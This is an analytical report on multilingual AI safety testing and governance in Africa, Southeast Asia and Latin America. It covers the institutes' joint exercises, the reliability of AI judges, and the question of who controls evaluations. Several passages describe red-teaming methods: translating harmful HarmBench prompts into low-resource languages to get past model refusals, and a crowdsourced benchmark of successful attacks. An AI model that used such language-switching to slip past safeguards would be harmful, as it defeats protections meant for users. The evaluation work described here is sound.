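The institutes fixed part of this problem in a later exercise by keeping the AI verdicts off the main annotation sheet. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this test of AI agents, models that can use tools for tasks such as sending messages or moving money. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in English and eight other languages, with 156 tasks in each. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, and the rest came from existing datasets.

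One agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the other about 23%. Pass rates were slightly higher in English overall, but only one of the two agents did better in English. The rates reflect both safety and competence, because on some tasks an agent also failed if it couldn't complete a harmless request. Translation added more of these failures. For example, a software tool could stop working if a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool.

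The AI judges did much worse here than in the chatbot exercise. One disagreed with humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili across most types of task, although Kiswahili was among the four languages with the least disagreement in the chatbot exercise. The models and tasks were different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a judge that works on Kiswahili conversations needs to be checked again before it is used on Kiswahili agents.

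### Settling disagreements

Native speakers disagree with each other too. Four Korean reviewers often reached different verdicts, and sometimes one reviewer changed a verdict on a second reading. Farsi and Telugu had only one annotator each, so nobody could tell how much the results for each language depended on that person.

Some disputes come from an unclear rule. The Cantonese annotator accepted an answer that explained how to make fake videos of a public figure, because it included a warning and the guidelines allowed it, though the annotator thought the guideline was questionable. Annotators in other languages rejected answers that gave a warning followed by harmful help, so part of the gap between languages may come from how people read the rules. That part is probably small, since Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches with English to real differences in the answers.

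Other disputes arise because the test doesn't specify whose law or customs apply. The Cantonese prompts used the dialect of Hong Kong, but the annotator judged the answers by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Organisers can prevent this by naming the intended users before anyone writes a prompt.

A better procedure would have two native speakers judge every answer without seeing each other's verdicts or the AI's. A third would review the disagreements, and the organisers would publish how often the first two agreed. The Japanese team suggests replacing one broad question with several simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether the model refused and whether the answer was acceptable. Their results together place each answer on a scale of harm. If annotators still disagree because their communities have different values, the report should show both verdicts.

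Annotators also need a way to change a bad rule. The institutes discussed and revised their definitions during the exercise, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) records that Kenya neither chose the models nor defined the measures.

Careful annotation can partly make up for a shortage of data. Mustafa and Wu describe a hate-speech detection competition in which annotators agreed with each other far more often in Bodo, a language of north-east India, than in English. The best automated system scored higher in Bodo, although the Bodo examples were also easier.

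### Repeating the runs

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time. The institutes compared three runs in English and two in Japanese, found them consistent enough, and used a single run for the analysis. They did not compare runs in Telugu or Kiswahili, where the models produced more nonsense and may also have been less consistent.

The number of prompts also affects how precise the results are. With 699 prompts and an acceptability rate of 85%, chance in the choice of prompts adds an uncertainty of about 3 percentage points either way. A 10-point gap between languages tested on the full set is therefore probably real, though bad translation could still cause some of it. With 156 agent tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the uncertainty is about 8 points, so small differences between languages could easily be due to chance.

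In a small study from September 2026, Gaikwad tested whether the language gap persisted in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. He machine-translated prompts from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and used a small AI model, Llama Guard 3 1B, to judge the answers. After he excluded the copyright prompts, 75 remained in each language.

| | Answers | Unsafe answers | Rate |
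|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75 | 0 | 0% |
| Five other languages together | 375 | 35 | 9.3% |

The true rate of unsafe answers in English could be above zero even though the test found none. If it were 2%, a test with 75 prompts would still find none about 22% of the time. At 4%, it would find none about 5% of the time, so the result only makes rates above roughly 4% unlikely.

The 375 other answers are also less informative than they seem, because they come from the same 75 prompts. The 35 unsafe ones could involve as few as ten prompts that failed in several languages. Gaikwad's significance test assumes that all the answers are independent, but comparing each language separately with English avoids that assumption. Tagalog had the smallest gap, with five prompts that got unsafe answers in Tagalog but safe ones in English, and none that did the reverse. If language made no difference,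 that result would be as likely as tossing five heads in a row, or one in 32. Swahili and Bengali each had eight such prompts, a one in 256 probability, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gaps.

The AI judge is a more serious problem. If it wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers in the other languages and none in English, about 18 of the 35 unsafe verdicts would be mistakes. Gaikwad acknowledges that no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba verdicts. He considers the rates a lower bound because machine translation loses slang and local references, but false alarms would inflate them. Native speakers could read the 35 flagged answers in an afternoon, along with a sample of those that passed.

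Even so, 9.3% is far below the 79% that Yong and colleagues measured in 2023, when they translated unsafe prompts into languages with little digital text and gave them to GPT-4. Gaikwad thinks two more years of multilingual safety training may explain the drop, though the models and prompts also differ. His test took about two hours on a personal computer, so a university without a large budget could repeat it with better translation and human judges.

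### UbuntuGuard

Two larger African projects started with people's own prompts. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can act as filters. The model gets a set of rules and a conversation between a user and a chatbot, and must judge whether the chatbot broke the rules. The test is built from questions by 155 experts, including doctors, teachers, religious leaders and lawyers, in six African countries. The experts had written 8,091 questions in seven languages for a Google pilot that *Amplify Initiative* (2025) describes.

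AI models, not the experts, wrote the test itself. Abdullahi and colleagues gave GPT-5 some of the experts' English questions and had it write five to eight rules for each. Two other AI models then wrote a pair of conversations, one that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate translated everything into African languages, and an automatic score filtered out poor translations. Four native speakers checked 20 items each, in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, to set the minimum score. No native speaker checked the other languages. The filter removed about a third of the test items, including everything in Tumbuka and three-quarters of the Igbo items.

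Abdullahi and colleagues measured performance with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Of the 15 models, 14 did worse when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language. The average score of the seven general-purpose models fell from about 97 in English to 73. Their average was 80 when the conversation was in an African language and the rules were in English.

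The best models scored above 98 on the English version, which used the same kind of African scenarios with the local norms spelled out in the rules, so these results don't show that African scenarios are harder than Western ones. Scores fell when the language changed, and errors by Google Translate may account for some of the drop. Abdullahi and colleagues also didn't compare UbuntuGuard directly with a translated Western test, so it isn't clear how much the experts' questions changed the result.

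### The African Trust and Safety benchmark

The other project was a public competition by GSMA, the mobile operators' association, and Zindi, a data science platform. In spring 2026, 320 participants submitted 42,329 attacks on language models. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* dates the finished benchmark to 29 July. The benchmark keeps 4,216 attacks, about one in ten, in 18 African languages and in mixtures of languages.

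Participants wrote the attacks themselves, and Zindi's rules required them to include an English version and the model's response. The organisers removed duplicates (meganomaly, 2026, *Final Scores Are Live*, Zindi). AI judges then scored each attack, partly for cultural specificity, and the organisers kept only those that produced the same unsafe behaviour when repeated under controlled settings. Repeating the attacks is an advantage over the institutes' single runs.

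The published procedure doesn't mention a panel of native speakers. Participants didn't have to be local experts either, since the competition drew on a community that spans more than 180 countries, according to MWC Barcelona. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* reports that a third of the tests are in Swahili and 78% are in Swahili, Hausa, Yoruba or Igbo. The institutes found AI judges especially unreliable on Swahili agent tasks, so native speakers should start by checking a sample of the Swahili tests.

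The most common risk categories are harmful instructions and illegal activity, which international benchmarks also cover. The local contribution may lie more in how people phrase requests than in new kinds of harm. The organisers haven't published a comparison with translated prompts, which would test this. The benchmark contains only attacks that worked, so it can't be used to measure how often a model fails in normal use. It is better suited to checking whether known weaknesses remain in a new version of a model.

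### Results on newer models

The joint exercise and Gaikwad's study used models from 2024. SAFARI includes some of the leading models of late 2025, which their developers have since replaced. Verma and colleagues gave each model two sentences, one mentioning a trait and the other a group. If the model inferred one from the other without supporting context, it had endorsed the stereotype. The table shows how often this happened, first in English and then in the local language.

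| Country and language | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Swahili | 36.2% / 38.8% | 22.0% / 17.0% | 28.5% / 26.9% |
| Ghana, Akan | 21.4% / 34.4% | 9.3% / 19.5% | 14.1% / 29.5% |
| Nigeria, Hausa | 18.7% / 30.7% | 7.8% / 16.8% | 15.8% / 30.2% |
| South Africa, Zulu | 16.0% / 18.6% | 4.5% / 4.2% | 12.1% / 17.8% |

The six models that Verma and colleagues tested stereotyped more in the local language than in English in 17 of 24 comparisons, including every one in Akan and Hausa, though the researchers emphasise that models often stereotyped more in English. Newer models weren't generally better. Gemini 3 Pro endorsed more stereotypes than Gemini 2.5 in all eight combinations of country and language, and GPT-5.1 endorsed more than GPT-4o in seven.

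Part of that increase may come from better language skills. Verma and colleagues suspect that models sometimes stereotype less in a local language because they can't produce meaningful text in it. If so, a newer model that is better at Akan could stereotype more. These rates are also a poor guide to whether the models refuse dangerous requests in Akan or Hausa, because endorsing a stereotype is a different failure from helping with a crime.

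## Dividing control of a shared evaluation

In the institutes' joint exercises, Kenyan staff wrote some of the tasks and judged the Kiswahili answers, but Singapore's institute ran the tests on the models. Whoever runs a model can reword a prompt, follow up on a strange answer or repeat the whole test after an update. A partner who receives a file of answers can only judge them. In the multilingual exercise, Japan's institute reran the Japanese prompts on its own system, but the institutes report no second run in Kiswahili.

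### Four questions about control

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, published in November 2026, Sumaya Adan, Joanna Wiaterek and five colleagues offer a framework for describing such arrangements. They call it PAAI, after its four headings: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power is about who decides what an evaluation tests and who controls the resources it runs on. Access covers the terms of use, such as who is eligible, how long access lasts and whether evaluators run the models themselves. An evaluation is adequate if it is rigorous and suits the place it is meant to inform. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, run the test, publish the results and continue their work without anyone else's approval.

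The researchers distinguish two kinds of authority over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what the evaluation tests and how answers are scored. Infrastructure authority is control of the computing power, data, money and model access the evaluation needs. Design authority has two levels, because a partner may write tasks without any say over the definitions of harm or the scoring rules. Combining the two kinds of authority gives four arrangements.

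| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls the resources | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Mostly outsiders | Outsiders | African hospitals supply scans for a study in Barcelona |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Outsiders | African researchers test companies' models with free credits |
| Execution without design | Outsiders | The evaluator | The EU AI Office runs cybersecurity tests that others designed |
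| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least partly | A Ugandan team tests speech models on a research grant |

More computing power would help a partner in the second arrangement but do little for one in the first, who also needs a say in the design.

### Twelve African projects

Adan's team searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects with enough documentation. Three researchers coded every project separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They did not publish how often they had agreed at first. The team also coded what the ten members of the institutes' network did in its three published exercises, which produced 29 records rather than 30 because the United States skipped the third exercise.

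Eight of the 12 projects ran tests and had an African evaluator, so the researchers could rate that evaluator's independence.

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual joint exercise (Kenya's role) | Outside | Outside | None |
| Joint exercise on AI agents (Kenya's role) | Shared | Outside | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (African-language benchmarks) | African | Outside | Partial |
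| InkubaLM (a language model built and tested by Lelapa AI, South Africa) | African | Partly African | Partial |
| Sunbird AI (speech recognition, Uganda) | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets, South Africa) | African | African | High |

Independence didn't require large sums. A Hewlett Foundation grant paid for the roughly 20 hours Sunbird used on high-end chips. The SAfriSenti team had no outside funding and relied on university computers, paid cloud services and volunteers who labelled tweets.

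The other four projects show that hardware isn't always what keeps African institutions out. The Barcelona team used a single ordinary graphics card to train software that reads fetal ultrasound scans, then tested it on scans from hospitals in five African countries. Their paper lists ten co-authors from African institutions but credits them only with collecting images. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Google tested medical chatbots' knowledge of African herbal remedies, and their paper has no co-author from an African institution. The last two projects, a Kenyan critique of an OpenAI medical benchmark and a Rwandan-led review of AI in universities, didn't involve running any models.

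### How much the ratings prove

The researchers conclude that a project's independence depends on who has authority over its infrastructure, but acknowledge that their definitions partly build in this link. They argue that the cases still show that authority over design alone never brought more than partial independence. However, their coding rules define "partial" as controlling design and publication while depending on infrastructure that others can withdraw, so a project that controlled its design but relied on outside infrastructure could hardly have received any other rating.

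The study is therefore better evidence of how common dependence is than of its effects. It includes no example of a provider cutting off an African team or suppressing a result. Uhura's researchers published their results for OpenAI's models even though OpenAI had given them free credits and employed several of the co-authors. That doesn't rule out subtler pressure, such as pressure to avoid tests that might annoy a provider.

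Some ratings also depend on how the researchers classify funding. They count a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count credits from a company as only partial control. Lelapa's rating follows that rule, since it used free Microsoft credits. Uhura and AfroBench also ran on credits, but the researchers rated their infrastructure authority as entirely external, possibly because Lelapa was testing its own model, while the benchmark teams needed access to models that companies controlled.

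The two projects with high independence didn't need a company's permission either, because Sunbird trained the models it tested and the SAfriSenti team adapted existing ones. Their success doesn't show that an African evaluator could test a frontier model on terms it set itself. None of the five projects that measured models' capabilities documents access to an unreleased model or to the internals of a proprietary one.

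### Kenya in two joint exercises

In the multilingual exercise of February 2025, Kenya's institute judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis. Singapore's institute ran the tests, wrote the annotation guide, and built the calculator that turned annotators' verdicts into scores.

Kenya did more in the July exercise on AI agents. It contributed ten tasks on fraud and phishing, and its staff wrote the simulated tools an agent would need to carry them out. Kenya and France were the only institutes to contribute new tasks without leading a part of the exercise. Kenya also translated tasks, judged Kiswahili results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. But its tasks made up only about 6% of the total, and Singapore ran them and provided the scoring rules. Australia, France and South Korea also helped with the design without leading, and all three ran models, whereas Kenya has no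 documented run in either exercise.

Income doesn't fully explain that. Canada is a rich country, but it is not recorded as running tests in any exercise, and its work on Cantonese and Farsi resembled Kenya's on Kiswahili. Japan ran its own tests in February but is not recorded as running any in July. Despite its computing power, the United States appears in the February records only as giving input on the cybersecurity analysis. Seah and colleagues write that the institutes split up that analysis in July for "efficient division of resources", so some members may have specialised.

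*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* leaves open whether Kenya chose its role, because public documents can't settle the question. The reports may also describe the lead institutes' work more fully than their partners'. The researchers plan to interview people who took part. It would be useful to ask them whether each institute could have run the tests at home if it had wanted to. Canada's answer might well differ from Kenya's, even though their recorded roles look alike.

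Kenya doesn't depend entirely on Singapore to repeat the multilingual test. Vij and colleagues published the prompts and measures through Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing toolkit, and anyone can download both models, so an institute with suitable hardware and staff could rerun the Kiswahili test without an invitation. The agent tests would be harder to repeat because one of the two agents in Singapore's part was a closed model that only its developer can make available.

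### Terms a partner can ask for

Adan's team turn their questions into five conditions that a partner can check against the published record of an exercise. They judge that the July exercise fully met none of them for Kenya. They don't estimate what the conditions would cost a lead institute, which a partner will need to know before negotiating.

With **direct model access**, the partner runs the models itself instead of receiving answers from the lead's platform. This is cheap for a chatbot test. The full Kiswahili test needs 1,398 answers, 699 from each model, which a rented server could produce in about four hours if each took ten seconds. The lead would also have to help the partner set up and check that different hardware didn't change the results. Japan and Australia compared results from different hardware in the multilingual exercise.

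Agent tests cost much more to run. The cybersecurity part had 119 tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write), so a full run of one model could use almost 3 billion tokens. But Seah and colleagues found that going from five attempts to ten didn't significantly reduce the uncertainty, and that success rates had mostly levelled off before 1 million tokens. Five attempts with a limit of 1 million tokens each would lower the maximum to about 600 million, though newer models might benefit from a higher limit. If the model is closed, the lead may not be free to share its access without the developer's agreement.

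**Leading one strand** would let the partner choose the harms, measures and scoring rules for part of the exercise. Kenya could lead a strand on mobile money fraud, for example. The overall lead would give up some of the uniformity that makes languages easier to compare, and might have to wait while the partner wrote its own guide. To keep some results comparable, all members could score a common core of tasks in the same way and report the partner's strand separately. The network already divides its exercises, with Singapore leading on fraud and leaks in July and the United Kingdom on cybersecurity. Leading a strand would also take up the partner's staff time. The July report lists four Kenyan contributors and about 12 from Singapore, so a Kenyan strand would have to start small or wait for more people.

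**Publication rights** allow the partner to publish its findings without the lead's approval. The lead would lose control over how the public first hears about the results. The partner's report could also name a model that the institutes had agreed to keep anonymous, or reveal a working attack method. The agreement could give the lead 30 days to ask the partner to remove such details, but no power to change the conclusions.

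**Multi-year renewal** matters because a single test doesn't measure the next version of a model. All 12 African projects relied on time-limited resources. None of the access programmes they used renews automatically, and the IrokoBench team had to combine five short-term sources. If the lead promises several years of computing power, it commits money that its own government may not have approved. The lead also can't guarantee access to a model that the developer retires. Letting partners keep the datasets and tools permanently would cost far less.

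A partner that can't get all four should probably start with direct access to open models and the right to keep the data. The lead institute gives up little by granting these, and they would let the partner repeat the work after the exercise ends. A partner that led a strand without direct access would have to wait for someone else to run its tests. Kenya has some bargaining power, because a lead institute without Kiswahili speakers can't check answers in Kiswahili.

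### A standing African institute

Better terms for each exercise wouldn't give Africa a permanent testing body. None of the 12 projects combined its own computing power with permanent staff and a multi-year mandate. Adan's team credits Kenya's institute with the staff and the mandate, but found no public record of dedicated computing power. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Kenya's special envoy on technology represented the country at the network's launch in November 2024. The envoy's office is better suited to negotiation than to laboratory work. It belongs to the president's office and the foreign affairs department, and InterMedia describes it as a diplomatic mission for emerging technologies.

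Segun and colleagues propose an African AI Safety Institute that would test locally developed models, study regional risks and develop policy. It would also seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. These jobs have very different requirements. A local developer might welcome a test of its farming chatbot, but testing a frontier model thoroughly may require a foreign company's cooperation.

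In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues for concentrating on harms that arise after release, such as unfair credit scoring. An institute that did this could examine many of these systems as an ordinary customer or with the ministry that had bought them, but it would have to rely on foreign institutes to test for dangerous capabilities before release. This division is reasonable at first, since those capabilities depend less on place than the harms do.

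Orembo wants the institute to operate through the African Union, because 54 separate institutes would stretch the continent's few specialists too thinly. In *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) prefer the Africa AI Council as host. The Council was initiated by Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 countries. They propose that it first convene a temporary group of experts and then create a permanent task force. They also suggest building on existing centres such as the ILINA Program, the Wits MIND Institute or Action Lab Africa.

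They expect this to be faster than building national capacity, which can take two years or more. But they expect the Council to focus on developing an AI industry and to avoid heavy regulation. A task force under the Council might face pressure to soften a report about a company investing in Africa. The task force's founding rules should therefore let it publish without the Council's approval.

The proposals aren't fully independent of each other, because Adan, Wiaterek and Abungu co-wrote Segun's paper. So did Stephanie Kasaon, who worked on Kenya's part of both joint exercises.

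Two existing centres could eventually take on part of this role. AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025) describes the University of Cape Town's hub as doing research and collaboration intended to inform African policy. On 27 October 2026, Eswatini's standards authority and a partner, AICE Africa, launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre. A standards authority is a promising host because it already handles certification and inspection. If governments bought only certified AI systems, companies would have a reason to submit them for testing. The centre's laboratory is still only a proposal. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that any certification service will depend on validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation.

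None of the three proposals includes a budget. A hypothetical budget of $2 million a year for an institute's staff and computing, split equally among the African Union's 55 members, would come to about $36,000 each. Even if the institute needed several times that amount, agreeing on a host and a director might be harder than finding the money.

Donors can act sooner, but their support usually lasts for a limited time. The Cape Town hub's donor-funded programme lasts three years, according to iAfrica's *UCT Launches African Hub on AI Safety*. Computing power may also become available closer to home. Zawya's *New frontier* reports that a new foundation in Kigali plans to support 10,000 researchers with grants and technical help. Cassava Technologies provides both its seed funding and computing power, so an institute that relied on the foundation would still depend on a single company.

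Orembo points out that even the established institutes test unreleased models through voluntary arrangements with developers. An African institute would have no legal right to the same access. Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in September 2026 that covers AI safety and evaluation, which shows that at least one developer will discuss evaluation with an African government. However, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) mentions no funding, computing power, tools or timetable.

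A regional body would have more bargaining power than Kenya alone. Segun and colleagues also propose an annual African Union forum that would negotiate with technology companies on behalf of its members. It could begin by asking for several years of access to released models, which is easier for a company to grant than access to unreleased ones. In the meantime, the institute could test models with downloadable weights without anyone's permission.

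A regional institute could also reproduce the imbalance it was meant to correct. If a laboratory in Nairobi ran all the models while Chad and Malawi supplied translations, those two countries would be in much the same position as Kenya in February 2025. The founding agreement would need to give the institute's members direct access, strands to lead and the right to publish.

### Southeast Asia and Latin America

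Southeast Asia is better placed because Singapore already has an institute that has led part of each of the three joint exercises. Chua, Tham and Okolo (2025), in *AI safety governance, the Southeast Asian way*, recommend that ASEAN harmonise its members' approaches and strengthen cooperation on research, training and risk management. Their recommendations draw partly on six roundtables with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups. Neighbouring countries could use Singapore's toolkit without waiting for a new regional body. If they ran it on their own computers and wrote some of their own tasks, they would avoid depending on Singapore as Kenya has.

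Latin America has no member in the institutes' network, so a regional body there would have neither Singapore's equipment nor Kenya's experience of joint testing. But it would need fewer translations, because tests in Spanish and Portuguese would reach most people in the region, while Segun and colleagues want benchmarks for at least 25 African languages. The multilingual and agent exercises of 2025 included neither Spanish nor Portuguese, so a Latin American team could start by translating the public Moonshot prompts and running them on the same two open models.

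## Consulting a region on a strategy or law

Officials who write AI rules for a whole region can't know how those rules will work in every country. They can consult people there, but the officials still decide what to do with the answers. The influence of the people consulted therefore depends heavily on when officials ask and whether they have to explain their decisions.

### Six steps and how they fail

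A regional body should start consulting before it settles the main choices, such as whether the text will be binding and which risks it will cover. Officials often start too late, after ministers have approved an outline and only the wording is still open.

Consultation organisers also have to choose whom to hear. Even an open online form favours people with a good internet connection, fluent English or French, and an employer who pays them to respond. Invitation-only events can be narrower still. The policy researcher Kristophina Shilongo (2025) notes in *A People-Centric Approach to AI in Africa Demands More Participation* that the Global AI Summit on Africa in Rwanda was by invitation only and aimed at executives, industry leaders and current or former officials.

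The third step is to publish a draft. Without one, people can comment only on themes such as "responsible AI", which few oppose. Mozambique finished consulting the public on a draft national strategy in June 2026, before sending it to the Council of Ministers, according to The Independent's *Mozambique moves to govern AI as more African states build laws*. A government can also still withdraw a draft easily. South Africa withdrew one and aims to have a revised AI policy by January 2027, as Mondaq's *AI Infrastructure Becomes Africa’s Next Strategic Investment Battleground* reports.

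Officials should then answer the comments and give reasons, whether or not they agree. If a ministry explains that it rejected a proposal because it would cost too much, the people who made the proposal can at least dispute the cost. They can't do this if the ministry reports only that "stakeholders broadly welcomed the approach".

Testing the text against capacity means counting the staff, money and laws that each duty would need. African Union (AU) member states tried a version of this with a continental framework on health data. In consultations that began in 2025, they compared its provisions with their own laws, institutions and digital health systems, and they validated it in October 2026 (allAfrica, *AU Member States Validate African Continental Health Data Governance Framework*, 2026). The announcement comes from the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, so it is better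 evidence of the method than of how well it worked. Drafters more often leave this count until after adoption, when it is much harder to remove a duty that countries lack the capacity to carry out.

The last step is revision, which fails if the deadline leaves no time for it. It can also go wrong when governments make final changes after public consultation ends. Publishing the revised text with the changes marked would let people object before the vote.

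### The African Union's strategy

The African Union took five years to go from a first request to an adopted AI strategy, and held public sessions on six days in that period. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, trace the process to a 2019 meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, where communications ministers asked for a working group on a common African position. The group first met in February 2021, chaired by Egypt, and produced little else publicly. In 2022, it became known that the AU's development agency was drafting a strategy, but Yilma and Wodajo couldn't tell whether this was the same project. The agency's draft, AUDA-NEPAD's *Artificial Intelligence Continental Roadmap for Africa* (2024), is dated February. That same month, the AU's Executive Council told another body, the AU Commission, to speed up work on a continental strategy.

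The Commission held online sessions from 19 to 24 April 2024 and accepted written comments until the 25th. Ministers had already approved a framework with the strategy's key elements in November 2023. Shilongo, writing with the civil society groups Pollicy and the Media Institute of Southern Africa, objects to the short notice and the lack of transparency. Participants had a concept note with four broad themes. The AU had consulted almost as briefly on its data policy framework in 2021, but it shared a text then.

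The Commission had a full draft, the African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), ready for validation two weeks after comments closed. The Executive Council adopted the final version, the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), in Accra in July. It lists about 45 contributors by name, all but three of them with an AU body, a regional economic community, a UN agency or another official organisation. Many more people may have spoken in online sessions, but the strategy gives only the topics of those sessions, not what participants asked for.

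Several things changed between May and July:

| Subject | Draft, May 2024 | Adopted text, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Africa's voice in global talks | A new African Alliance on AI, acting as a political bloc | The AU Commission, with a coordination mechanism |
| Research and advice on governance | A regional AI observatory | An advisory board |
| AI experts moving between countries | Visa-free travel | Programmes to make movement easier |
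| Foreign rules to learn from | No examples | The EU AI Act and its Canadian and British counterparts |
| Information integrity and media literacy | Not one of the 14 action areas | The seventh of 15 action areas |
| Cost | "ZZZ million" | No figure |

The public consultation is unlikely to have caused these changes, because it ended before the Commission wrote the May draft. Governments and AU officials were still working on the text, and several changes suit them. For example, the alliance would have been a new body, but the final version has the Commission lead instead. The executive summary also lost its references to freedom of expression, ethnic minorities and racial stereotypes, along with a passage on start-ups checking their effects on human rights. Some of this may be ordinary editing, since the final strategy still includes human rights and gender equality among its principles.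 But the AU gave no reasons for the changes, so civil society groups can't tell whether their points were rejected on substance or cut in routine editing.

By the time those groups protested, it was too late to change the text. Shilongo and the two organisations sent AU leaders an open letter on 22 July, three days after the Council's session ended. Close to 45 organisations and individuals signed it, and several asked where they could get a copy of the strategy. The AU hadn't replied when Shilongo wrote about the letter.

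Yilma and Wodajo offer a good explanation for the rush. The UN was negotiating its Global Digital Compact for a summit that September, and African diplomats needed a common position in time. The head of the AU Commission told ministers that the strategy would serve as an advocacy text in those talks. This may be why it has no budget or inspector, since an advocacy text doesn't need them.

African conditions shaped the strategy's content. Its drafters gave priority to agriculture, health and education, and treated enforcing existing data, consumer and competition laws as the first step in governing AI. They also accepted that the AU must tailor its support to each country because electricity, broadband, skills and legislation differ. But they also called for independent oversight institutions in member states, public registers of AI systems, and a regional ethics board to review large AI projects.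 Ministers adopted these proposals before anyone had estimated what they would cost. The Commission was to write a five-year implementation plan afterwards, so whether there was capacity to carry out the proposals would be assessed only after their adoption.

Outsiders had another chance to comment on that plan. In *Data access essential for implementing AU’s Continental AI Strategy*, members of the African Alliance for Access to Data respond to a draft of it with detailed suggestions on data access and open science. A review of the whole strategy is due in 2027, before a second phase of work starts in 2028. For that review, the AU could publish a draft early and answer comments on it, which it did not do in 2024.

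### ASEAN's guide and the technology companies

ASEAN instead chose a voluntary guide on AI governance and ethics, which mainly covers how companies should manage the AI systems they build or use. Ministers agreed in February 2023 to develop the guide, according to Reuters' *South-East Asia to set 'guardrails' on AI with new governance code* (2023), and adopted it a year later.

The charge that technology companies shaped the guide is based mostly on Reuters' *Southeast Asia eyes hands-off AI rules, defying EU ambitions* (2023). Reuters had seen a confidential draft, and three sources said that ASEAN was sending it to companies for feedback. Meta, IBM and Google had received it. Because the draft was confidential, a Thai consumer group or an Indonesian union that hadn't been sent it couldn't comment.

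This is strong evidence of unequal access but weak evidence that the companies changed the guide. Showing influence would require the draft from before the companies saw it, their comments and the final text. The guide's preference for voluntary measures probably comes at least partly from Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework*, which supplied much of the guide's structure and was first published in 2019, long before ASEAN circulated the draft. Companies may still have had some influence, because Singapore had consulted industry on its framework too.

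EU officials also wanted a say. Reuters reports that they toured Asian countries in 2023 to persuade governments to adopt rules like Europe's. They made little headway with ASEAN, which was open about its preference. A headline in its March 2024 business bulletin called the guide "business-friendly" (ASEAN, 2024). A special edition a few months later reported that business representatives themselves considered an inclusive policymaking process crucial (ASEAN, 2024).

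Because the October 2023 draft was confidential, the public can't make the kind of comparison that is possible for the AU. The later additions are easier to follow. In January 2025 ministers added a guide on generative AI, which covers matters such as incident reporting, testing and labelling AI-made content, and again closely follows a Singaporean framework. Borrowing from Singapore is efficient because it has far more AI expertise than most other members, but it means that a Laotian or Cambodian official starts from Singapore's assumptions about what a company can do.

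The guide accommodates local differences mostly by leaving countries free to take different approaches. Asia News Network (2023) reported that even the 2023 draft included a request for companies to consider countries' cultural differences. Because companies do the work and no regulator has to check it, the guide suits countries with very few regulators, but companies can also ignore it without penalty.

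### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil has left a much fuller public record. The lower house of Congress passed a short bill of AI principles in 2021. The Senate then asked a commission of 18 jurists to write a more substantial text. They held public hearings with more than 50 speakers, received about 100 written submissions and published a final report of over 900 pages in December 2022. The Senate's president introduced their text as Bill 2338 in May 2023.

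Although the process was open, the drafters were not representative. Civil society groups objected that the commission had no Black or Indigenous members, in a country where more than half the population is Black or of mixed race. They could raise this because the commissioners' names were public. Hearings brought in some of the missing perspectives, but witnesses speak for only a few minutes and can't argue over every article as commissioners can.

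A Senate committee revised the bill repeatedly during 2024 and published its drafts. Three changes stand out:

- **The regulator.** The jurists had left the government to choose an authority. The Senate's version gives the national data protection authority the job of coordinating existing regulators, such as those for banking and health.
- **Copyright.** Senators added a chapter that would make AI developers pay for protected works they use in training.
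- **Social media.** An interim draft classed the algorithms that recommend posts on large platforms as high-risk. Senators took them off the list shortly before the vote, after opposition members argued that the rule would lead to censorship.

The full Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the lower house, which could change it again. Anyone can find out, to within days, when the social media clause was removed and which senators had asked for its removal. The record doesn't include what lobbyists told those senators in private, but it leaves much less unknown than anything available for ASEAN.

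The final text reflects Brazil's institutions. It relies on existing regulators, so the country does not need to build a large new agency, and officials who already know banks oversee credit scoring. The jurists also defined direct and indirect discrimination in the bill, so a system can break the law by having discriminatory effects that nobody intended. The overall design is still recognisably European, with some uses banned and heavier duties for a list of high-risk ones.

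A national legislature has advantages over a regional body because it works in one language, must keep records, and has members who stand for election. The AU, by contrast, has 55 member states and at least four working languages. But publishing successive drafts costs very little, and the AU and ASEAN could do at least that without a parliament.

### How European rules spread

Companies go along with the Brussels effect because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two. Governments go along with it because copying the European text gives them professional drafting for free, in a form their trading partners already know. Ethiopia's draft AI law is an example of copying. Yilma and Wodajo describe its approach as largely similar to the EU AI Act's, with rules graded by risk and a ban on certain systems.

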